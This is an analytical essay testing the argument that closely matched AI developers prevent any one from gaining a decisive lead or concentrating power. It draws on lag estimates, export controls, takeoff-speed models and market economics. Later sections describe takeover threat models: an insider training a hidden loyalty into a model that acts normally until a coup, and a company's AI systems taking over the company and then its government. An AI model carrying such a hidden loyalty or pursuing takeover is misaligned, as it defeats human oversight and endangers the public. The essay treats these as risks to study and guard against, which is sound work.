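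By the time the follower in this example matches one of the leader's models, the leader has trained newer ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. Combined with a tenfold yearly improvement in methods, that is equivalent to 50 times more computing power each year. If the follower's resources grow at the same pace but remain a tenth of the leader's, it trails by log 10 / log 50 years, or about seven months. If distillation cuts the effective gap from tenfold to threefold, it trails by three or four months.

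The estimate matches the lag of about four months that Epoch measured for open-weight models, though this is partly luck because the inputs are so uncertain. The more useful result is that the lag depends little on the gap in computing power. Doubling the leader's advantage from tenfold to twentyfold adds only two months. This would explain how developers with much less money have stayed within months of the leaders, and it is the best argument for premise 2. The result assumes that the follower gets the same improvements in method as the leader, at about the same time.

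### What pushes developers apart

Some improvements may help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times more efficient in very small training runs and 26 times more efficient in runs 30 times larger. If other innovations follow this pattern, a smaller developer that copies one exactly will still gain less from it than the leader. But frontier training runs are billions of times larger than these experiments, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at that scale.

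Developers also need computing power to find improvements, and Epoch AI reports that they use most of theirs on experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent.

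Money doesn't guarantee a leading model. Second Thoughts counted five companies able to spend billions on one and judged in the spring of 2026 that Google, Meta and xAI were getting poor results for the money. That judgment looks too harsh on Google after its autumn releases. But OpenAI and Anthropic seem to benefit from a cycle in which success attracts investors, customers and talented staff, who help produce more success. This cycle could keep two companies ahead of the rest even if no AI system improves itself.

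American export controls add to China's shortage of chips. Until recently they left a large gap, because they covered the sale of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in another country's data center. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licenses for advanced chips sent to overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that the rule extends license requirements to five more countries. Inquisitr wrote that the rule would take effect in 90 days, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the date as November 19. Either way, it is too early to see any effect on Chinese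 models.

A leader can also prevent rivals from distilling its best model by withholding access, as Anthropic largely did with Claude Mythos Preview. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, reported private fears in China about this kind of closed American model. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that the damage from losing distillation would probably be temporary, because some Chinese developers never needed it and a domestic industry could supply the missing data. Independent developers would probably suffer more, it argues, than large technology companies, which have their own data.

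The withheld model may matter more as a research tool. If AI speeds up AI research, the company with the best unreleased model improves its methods faster than its followers, who no longer get the same improvements at the same time. There are early signs of a speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. In April, Epoch AI described the gains to research as perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

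Even a substantial speed-up could take years to widen the lag much. Suppose the leader's methods begin to improve twentyfold a year while the follower's still improve tenfold, and both keep increasing their computing power fivefold a year. A follower that starts seven months behind would be just under ten months behind two years later. The lag would grow much faster only if each improvement in AI produced a larger one. Epoch AI finds this plausible but uncertain. Published estimates disagree on whether the process would accelerate or die out, and a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow it.

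### Anthropic's claim about a 12 to 24 month lead

On May 14, 2026, Anthropic argued in *2028* that American policy could keep Chinese models from staying close to American ones. It said that Chinese developers had world-class talent but were limited by too little computing power, and that they had kept up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If the United States and its allies closed these routes, Anthropic wrote, it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". It asked for tighter export controls and more money to enforce them, legal clarity that distillation attacks are illegal, and support for exports of American AI.

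The evidence about chips is fairly strong. Anthropic cites a federal case over $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers, and a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. It also cites an analysis of company plans that projects Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese developers have said similar things. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, suggesting that the gap with American AI may be widening.

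A lead of 12 to 24 months is harder to get from chips alone. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. By the earlier formula, that advantage gives a lead of about a year if methods improve twofold a year, and seven months if they improve tenfold. A 24-month lead would require 100 times China's computing power in the first case and 2,500 times in the second. These numbers are rough, partly because a country's total computing power is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run. So the upper half of Anthropic's range also requires Chinese developers to fall behind in methods. Anthropic expects this to happen because more computing power allows more experiments and because its models increasingly help to build their successors.

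Anthropic would profit from the policies it proposes. It sells access to closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and it has few sales to lose in China because it doesn't offer Claude commercially there. Chinese state media focused on this motive. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an industry observer, Xiang Ligang, who called similar proposals from Anthropic's chief executive "groundless" and "hostile". Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) had already criticized the May paper as ill-timed. A commercial motive is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't explain why Chinese models are close.

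Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, objected to the goal itself. In a personal post translated by Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he wrote that the most advanced AI should be open and cheap for everyone, and that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. So Liu, like Sacks, worried about one company's dominance, but he had an American company in mind.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputed the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He noted that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while the new paper predicted it by 2028. If it takes a decade, export controls have more time to backfire by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Ding also thought a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle claims about pirated books was poorly placed to complain about copying.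 That criticism of Anthropic is fair, but it doesn't affect how much distillation helps.

The independent researchers support Anthropic's account of the causes more on chips than on distillation. Beren doubts that losing access to American models would slow Chinese developers massively. According to Interconnects, fully blocking distillation is almost impossible, and restricting chip sales would do far more. If they are right, the policies could lengthen the lead by some months, but a two-year lead would depend mainly on how much AI speeds up research at the leading companies.

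### What would show the closeness ending

The record since 2023 comes from a period when leaders usually sold access to their best models within months of finishing them, and when people did most of the research. As long as both remain true and the best followers have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power, those followers will probably stay within a year of the frontier, and often within six months. The record is a poor guide to which followers will keep up, as Meta's slump and recovery showed.

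OpenAI and Anthropic are close because they have comparable money, chips and staff, so neither needs to copy the other to keep up. Second Thoughts found it impossible to guess whether either would pull ahead. But their closeness is easier to lose than closeness that comes from copying, since it could end if one automated its research well before the other.

The time followers take to match a particular ability is a better sign of whether they are falling behind than the gap in scores, because the gap also widens when everyone speeds up. That time is best measured on tests with private questions. One slow case would prove little, since GPT-4 led Epoch's general index for almost a year before rivals caught up. It would be a break with the past if no rival matched the leader within a year for two or three generations in a row.

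If a leading developer stopped releasing its best models, outsiders would not see in time that it had pulled ahead. They would have to track the possible causes of a lead instead: each developer's share of the world's computing power, how much research its AI systems do, and how long it uses new models internally before releasing them. Companies publish little of this information, and the reports California requires on internal use cover its risks rather than how far ahead the models are.

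## How large a lead would be decisive

Premise 3 is that none of the developers will gain a decisive lead, since they are close together. Sacks didn't say how far ahead a developer would have to be to dominate the others, and nobody can check the inference without some idea of the answer.

The usual definition of a decisive advantage comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, gives it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A company could win most of the market for AI, or a country could have the world's best army, without meeting this standard. The definition concerns what a developer is able to do, so one that had the advantage might choose not to use it. Grace notes that a very capable AI system doesn't give anyone a decisive advantage if many different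 parties control copies of it.

### The lag and the length of the takeoff

Bostrom compares the lag between two projects with the duration of the takeoff. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or centuries, as the economist Robin Hanson recounts on Overcoming Bias. If a takeoff lasts a week and the second project is a month behind, the first project finishes before the second begins, even if they were closely matched until then. If it lasts thirty years, many projects go through it at the same time, and a one-month lead hardly matters.

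Moderate takeoffs are harder to judge, because the leader and the follower are both in the middle of one. Bostrom thought that if progress keeps accelerating, a project only slightly behind could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. Suppose the leader's ability doubles in six months, then three months, then six weeks, then three weeks, and a follower goes through the same sequence three months later. After six months, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower. Shortly after month eleven, it is 4.8 times as capable, though the follower is still three months behind.

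A steadier takeoff would leave a follower less far behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. At an even pace, a follower three months behind would trail by less than 7 percentage points. But Davidson expects significantly superhuman AI within a year after that, and three months might matter much more by then.

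The lags measured so far favor Sacks. According to Grace's summary, leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and Hanson understood Bostrom to expect lags more like the years and decades that have separated nations. The top AI companies have been closer together than that. But premise 3 also requires any takeoff to be long compared with the lag, and the small gap between companies today isn't evidence of how long a takeoff would last.

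### What a lag of three months is worth

If ability doubles every D months, a leader L months ahead has 2^(L/D) times the follower's ability. If D gets shorter, this ratio grows even if the lag stays the same.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

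| Lag | Leader's advantage if ability doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.35 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 100 times |

On this measure, a three-month lead is now about as large as a six-month lead was in early 2025. The best public model that Kinniment and colleagues tested has a time horizon of up to 27 hours. A model six months behind it would have a horizon of about 8.5 hours at the current pace of progress, or about 15 hours at the earlier pace. The last two rows cover the 12 to 24 months by which Anthropic hopes America can lead China.

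A time horizon is only a proxy for power. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are much tidier than ordinary work. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Nobody knows how to convert a horizon three times as long into military or economic strength. The longer horizon might let the leader finish projects that its rival can't, or it might make little difference because the work depends on something else.

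In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects both models equally does not change their ratio. If the November estimate is equally robust, a three-month lag corresponds to a ratio between 1.7 and 1.9.

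A more serious problem is that abilities may be growing more slowly in real work than on METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, he found that the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, D is longer than 3.6 months for real work, and the ratios in the table are too high.

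### Leapfrogging and a faster leader

Sacks said, in a remark reprinted by Marginal Revolution, that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid takeoff. He is right about a fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense, because companies improving at the ordinary rate could not overtake one improving many times faster.

The leapfrogging among AI companies in 2025 should change forecasts for later years only a little. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone in early 2025 thought there was a 10 percent chance that a fast takeoff was already under way, a 45 percent chance that one would begin later and a 45 percent chance that none ever would. The leapfrogging rules out the first possibility and leaves the other two equally likely, so the total chance of a fast takeoff falls only from 55 to 50 percent.

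Leapfrogging can also continue after AI starts to speed up AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

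This estimate is rough. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Still, the faster progress began around October 2025, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all led Epoch's general index at some point in the months that followed. A slow takeoff may therefore have begun without stopping the leading developers from overtaking one another.

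A much larger speed-up could greatly increase the leader's advantage. Suppose a leader is three months ahead, and its progress becomes ten times faster once it reaches some level of ability. By the time the follower reaches that level three months later, the leader has made 30 months' progress at the old rate. If the follower then speeds up tenfold too, the lag remains three months, but it now equals 30 months of progress at the old rate. If the old doubling time was 3.6 months, the leader's advantage rises from 1.8 times to about 320 times. If it was seven months, the advantage rises from 1.35 times to about 20 times.

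The two companies might have traded the lead every few months until that point. In this example, the outcome depends only on which company is ahead when the speed-up begins, and such frequent changes would make that partly a matter of luck.

The example assumes that progress becomes ten times faster, which is much harder than making researchers ten times faster. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes from better methods and from more computing power for training, and faster researchers directly improve only the methods. So to double the overall pace, methods have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments. If experiments and researchers' work matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for ideas getting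 harder to find, Cotra concludes that Anthropic's researchers may be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff there informally put it at about twelve times.

If researchers at the leading company became ten times faster but the company's progress only doubled, the company would make six months' progress in the three months before its rival caught up. Its advantage would then be 3.2 times instead of 320 times. Under Cotra's assumptions, making progress ten times faster would require researchers to work roughly 200 to 360 times as fast, even before ideas got harder to find.

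Cotra nevertheless thinks the process could compound quickly, because better AI would speed up the researchers further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and they expect AI systems that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 percent, so the new forecasts could easily be wrong too. If a takeoff lasted only about a year, a three-month lag would be a quarter of it.

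### Kokotajlo's argument from a slow takeoff

A decisive lead might not require a fast takeoff. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) starts from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. People often cited Christiano to argue that no single project could pull away from the rest in such a future. Kokotajlo accepted the forecast but still estimated at least a 30 percent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

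His evidence came from military history. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. On an Elo scale for war, he guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above the whole world of 1910, which would give it roughly a 90 percent chance of winning. If a 30-year lead was enough then, and change becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in future.

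By this standard, it matters a good deal whether the lag is three months or six. Three months is equivalent to 30 years only if change is 120 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, which is just outside Christiano's range, while six months requires change to be 60 times faster, which is within it. Kokotajlo overstated the six-month case by equating six months with 15 to 150 years. Christiano's range of 10 to 100 times makes six months equivalent to 5 to 50 years, and much of that falls short of Kokotajlo's own 30-year standard.

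He also had to explain how one project could stay ahead. He imagined the leading companies living on money from investors or governments, keeping their own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. The leader would only need more secret discoveries than any single rival, rather than having to out-invent the rest of the world combined, and those discoveries would help it make further ones faster.

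In early 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew this part of the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, its lead in time shrinks. Suppose a rival would need three years to find everything the leader has kept secret. If public research makes both companies ten times faster, the rival needs less than four months.

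The correction weakens Kokotajlo's argument most when developers share their methods. He still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. Leading developers now keep much of their research secret. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes it knows things that would help its rivals. Nobody outside the companies can say whether any of them does close to 30 percent of the relevant research.

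### What could hold a leader back

Kokotajlo's critics can point to leaks and imitation. He once expected leaks and spying to increase only a little while research became much faster, because people and institutions would stay much the same. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But software is far easier to copy than a bomb factory, and Kokotajlo now takes the threat of theft more seriously. In the November forecast, he, Lifland and their colleagues say that if American companies soon train an AI that can replace their researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights.

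Stealing the leader's model would narrow the gap but might not close it. In the tenfold example, if a thief needed a month to get the stolen model running, the leader would by then have made another ten months of progress at the old rate. Imitating released products would be even slower, and impossible if the leader stopped releasing them.

Computing power limits how much AI a leader can run, as well as the research to develop it. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz argues that if AI can do most kinds of work, economic power will depend heavily on how much AI a country can run. A rival with a slightly weaker model and many more chips might then get more done than the leader. The size of the gap still matters, because extra chips would not help the rival with tasks its model couldn't do at all.

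New weapons and factories also take time to build. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review argued that a software advantage has to produce some advantage outside software before it becomes a strategic threat. Suppose a leader's AI designs a much better military drone that takes two years to manufacture in large numbers. A follower that develops the same design three months later could have its own drones three months after the leader. The leader might use those months to design something better, but it would have to build that too. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, which don't need factories.

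Christiano doubted that a small group could dominate. In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, he estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. The required increase falls as budgets grow, however, so a developer spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold increase. One reader objected that dominating the world's armies might be enough, even without controlling half of its economy. Christiano replied that war requires large investments in people and equipment, and that governments would probably seize a dominant company's assets before it could use them.

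Nuclear weapons increase the lead in AI that one state would need to dominate another. A country that could survive a first strike and retaliate doesn't have to match its rival's AI to resist it. Even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons in the 1940s may not have been decisive. One of Grace's readers thought the United States could have used it to dominate the world, and another answered that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry. The "MAIM" in Mowshowitz's title stands for "mutual assured AI malfunction", the idea that states would sabotage a rival's AI project before it gave the rival dominance.

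Deterrence could fail if AI made it possible to find hidden submarines, intercept missiles or disable the systems that control them. Mowshowitz lists drone swarms, new kinds of electromagnetic pulse and decisive cyberweapons as possible routes to military dominance. A 1.8-fold advantage on software tasks gives little reason to expect any of these. A 300-fold advantage might, but nobody has experienced a gap that large.

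Some people think competition between the United States and China is too close for either country to dominate. The best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind in general ability in early December, and theft could keep the lag short. Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail* also says that China isn't "at all out of the game yet", but it concludes that the race matters enormously because superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". The two views differ mainly on how fast AI will improve once it can do most of the research.

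Christiano thought a major power might gain a large enough technological lead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He thought it much less plausible that a company could do so. Kokotajlo replied in his review that a company wouldn't need to fight its government, because it might gain control of it through lobbying and activism that AI had made far more effective. He usually imagined this happening after the company's own AI systems had taken over the company. China's closeness in AI capabilities would do little to prevent this, since the company would have to outmatch only the institutions and rivals in its own country.

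## Whether several near-equal developers disperse power

Sacks welcomed close competition because he thought it kept power spread out. The lack of a decisive lead isn't enough to show that power is spread out, since "concentration" can mean that few organizations have an ability, that few companies sell a product, or that a few people have power over everyone else.

Exclusive access to a capability, market power and political power can each occur without the others. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, only Anthropic and its chosen partners could use the model's ability to build exploits, but customers could still buy AI from many other companies, and Anthropic governed nobody. A village may have a single bakery even though half the villagers can bake, and the baker has power only over the price of bread. A military junta can rule a country using rifles that dozens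 of companies sell and millions of people know how to fire.

Capability parity makes a monopoly less likely, because customers can switch, but it doesn't guarantee a market with many sellers. Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A market split equally among five companies scores 5 × 20² = 2,000, and one split equally between two scores 5,000. Under the US government's 2023 merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so even the five-company market would qualify.

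### Why rivalry might protect liberty

Sacks was mostly worried about the third kind of concentration. In a post reprinted by Marginal Revolution, he compared the AI future he feared to the "Twitter Files", internal documents about how Twitter moderated posts and dealt with government officials. He read them as evidence that a company's safety team could become a tool of state censorship. If one AI company answered most people's questions, officials would need only that company's help to shape the answers.

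The idea that rivals protect everyone else is much older than AI. James Madison defended the separation of powers in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) by arguing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Milton Friedman applied similar reasoning to markets in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), arguing that people the authorities dislike can find another employer if employers compete. One of his examples was the Hollywood blacklist of suspected communists, which broke down partly because producers kept buying good scripts that blacklisted writers sold under other names. Competition gave these writers only limited protection, since competing studios had agreed to the blacklist and it lasted more than a decade.

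A standard model from competition economics explains why such agreements get harder to maintain as the number of companies grows. Suppose n equal companies agree to censor their models and share a total profit of Π each year. A company that breaks the agreement takes the whole market for one year, after which competition removes everyone's profit. If a dollar next year is worth δ dollars today, a company keeps to the agreement only when

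Π / (n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The agreement holds only if δ, the weight companies place on future profits, is at least 0.5 with two companies and at least 0.8 with five. This supports Sacks's preference for five competitors over two. But the model assumes that customers notice the censorship and leave because of it, and that the government doesn't punish the company that breaks the agreement.

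### One government and its suppliers

A government needs every company's cooperation for some purposes and only one company's for others. To keep a fact from the public, it has to persuade all of them, because people can ask a different model. To run a surveillance program, it needs one willing supplier. If each company independently has a 20 percent chance (an invented figure) of agreeing to an abusive request, the government's chances of getting what it wants are:

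| What the government needs | One company | Five equally capable companies |
|---|---|---|
| Every company agrees (censorship) | 20% | 0.03% |
| At least one agrees (surveillance) | 20% | 67% |

Sacks's own example, censorship, is therefore the one in which rivalry helps most. For surveillance, equally capable rivals make the abuse easier.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic resembles the second row. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei would not give way over concerns that the military could use the company's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government labeled the company a supply chain risk. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*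 (Popular AI, 2026), the government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it.

In August, a federal judge in California blocked those measures and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another provider. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. Huamani explains that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized.

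A company that refuses a government request is easier to replace when its rivals are equally capable. Anthropic's refusal could keep Claude out of a surveillance program, but it could prevent the program only if the other developers refused too. A sole supplier could have bargained harder, though the government would also have had more reason to take control of it. A court, rather than rivalry among developers, partly protected Anthropic from punishment.

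A shared customer also undermines the assumption that the five companies decide independently, since one official can offer them all the same contract or threaten them all with the same penalty. Shared suppliers create a similar weakness. Most developers depend on Nvidia for chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes both Nvidia's best chips and the ones Google designs for itself. Anyone who could cut off that supply could pressure all five developers at once. A rival with an equally good model would not reduce that leverage unless it had its own source of chips.

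### An insider's coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people might use advanced AI to seize a state. At present, anyone who attempts a coup needs the cooperation of many others, who can refuse. In Moscow in August 1991, commandos refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, plotters might no longer need their cooperation.

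The paper identifies three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could openly deploy AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone inside a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until the coup. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities useful for a coup, such as military planning, hacking and weapons design.

Parity among developers helps most when the danger is that one group has exclusive access to the most capable AI. If courts, legislators and other companies can use equally capable AI, they have a better chance of noticing a coup plot and defending their computer networks. But they need that access before the coup begins, and equally capable released models may not be enough if the plotters have a better unreleased model or far more computing power.

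A hidden loyalty is harder for rivals to counter. If an engineer at one company secretly made the software that controls an army's drones loyal to a general, another company might have an equally capable model, but that model would not control any drones. It could help earlier if the army let the rival company inspect the drone software for tampering. The army could also divide its purchases equally among five suppliers so that one engineer could compromise only a fifth of the drones, though a fifth might be enough if those drones guarded the capital.

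Parity among developers is even less useful against a head of state who openly wants obedient AI systems, because that leader can buy them from any company that agrees. The same problem arises in the surveillance case, though the stakes there are lower.

The paper's proposals include rules against AI systems assisting coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful abilities among several groups. The first two make sense for every frontier developer, even if their capabilities are nearly equal. So a law meant to prevent a small group from taking power could still have a purpose if no developer leads. Premise 4 leaves this out because it covers only one developer's dominance over its rivals.

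Such rules become more urgent as armies and governments hand over more work to AI. Whatever happened in the AI market, a country would be much safer from this kind of coup if it kept people in the positions where refusing an order could stop one.

### Models that fail together

If one company's servers go down, its customers can switch to an equally capable rival within hours. Having that rival helps less if both companies' models make the same mistake.

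*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that still holds, near-equal developers at the frontier provide less variety than their number suggests.

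Picking at random is a low standard, though, because writers of multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong answers tempting, and those answers would attract independent thinkers too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement the researcher expects, including how they account for differences in question difficulty.

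*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) has a similar problem. It found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all the models forecast the same outcomes. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently.

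Counting how often every model fails on the same problem is more informative than comparing models in pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, while correlations between pairs of models predicted only about 2 percent. Seventeen is a small number that a few errors in the answer key could inflate, but the result suggests that pairwise comparisons understate the risk of all the models failing together.

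Models do not always share failures, either. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between the errors of Claude and Gemini, the two best models on its test, while every pair within a group of weaker models had a correlation above 0.85. Kim and colleagues found the opposite pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, for 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly. The majority answer was correct on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

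Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a formula from statistics to calculate how much variety is worth. If N models each have errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding models reduces the variance specific to each model but not the variance they share. Ross and colleagues had seven models make trading decisions in 64 invented market situations, then removed the part of each decision that simply responded to a gap between price and true value. They estimated that the remaining variance was 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for an unlimited number, which implies about 0.012 for five. Five competitors therefore provide most of the possible reduction, but more than half of the original variance remains. Whether two models came from the same company made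 no significant difference to how similarly they behaved.

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the AI traders brought prices closer to the true value. When every trader received commentary that put the true value 25 to 30 percent lower than reported, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Each simulated market used only one family of models, so the experiment shows how badly one model can fail when many traders use it, but doesn't test whether a mix of models from different companies would have done better.

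Similar models can also affect people much as concentrated power would, even if no AI company dominates the market. In a hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues assumed that each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 percent got none. Careful human recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too, as unsuited to the job. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has less chance of a fresh judgment from another employer.

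### What compliance costs

Critics of rules for frontier AI firms say the rules concentrate the market, because large companies can afford lawyers and reports more easily than their smaller rivals can. The size of this effect depends on how much compliance costs.

One such rule, proposed under the Biden order, would have required companies to report every three months on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. The Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year in total and that the rule would cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced".

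Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divides the hours among 15 companies, which gives 333 hours each. Rinehart quotes a California study that puts lawyers' wages at about $100 an hour, and at that rate each company would spend about $33,000 a year. Industry groups called the official estimate much too low. The highest figure Rinehart cites is $815,500 per company per year, from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who has no obvious expertise in AI developers' costs.

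Even that figure is only 0.16 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the fuller state duties begin, and 0.08 percent of the $1 billion research budget in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule. A fixed cost weighs more heavily on smaller companies, and a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend a hundredth of the share that one with $500 million would. But a difference of less than 0.16 percent of revenue is unlikely to decide which companies survive.

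These estimates could be badly wrong. Rinehart reports that a 2018 Government Accountability Office review found one official paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. The state laws also require more than the federal proposal did, including published safety frameworks and, in Illinois, independent audits. If they cost ten times the highest estimate, a company at the revenue threshold would spend a noticeable 1.6 percent of its revenue on compliance. A power to delay releases could burden a company far more than paperwork, since a few months' delay can be as long as the whole gap between competitors.

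### Thresholds and growing companies

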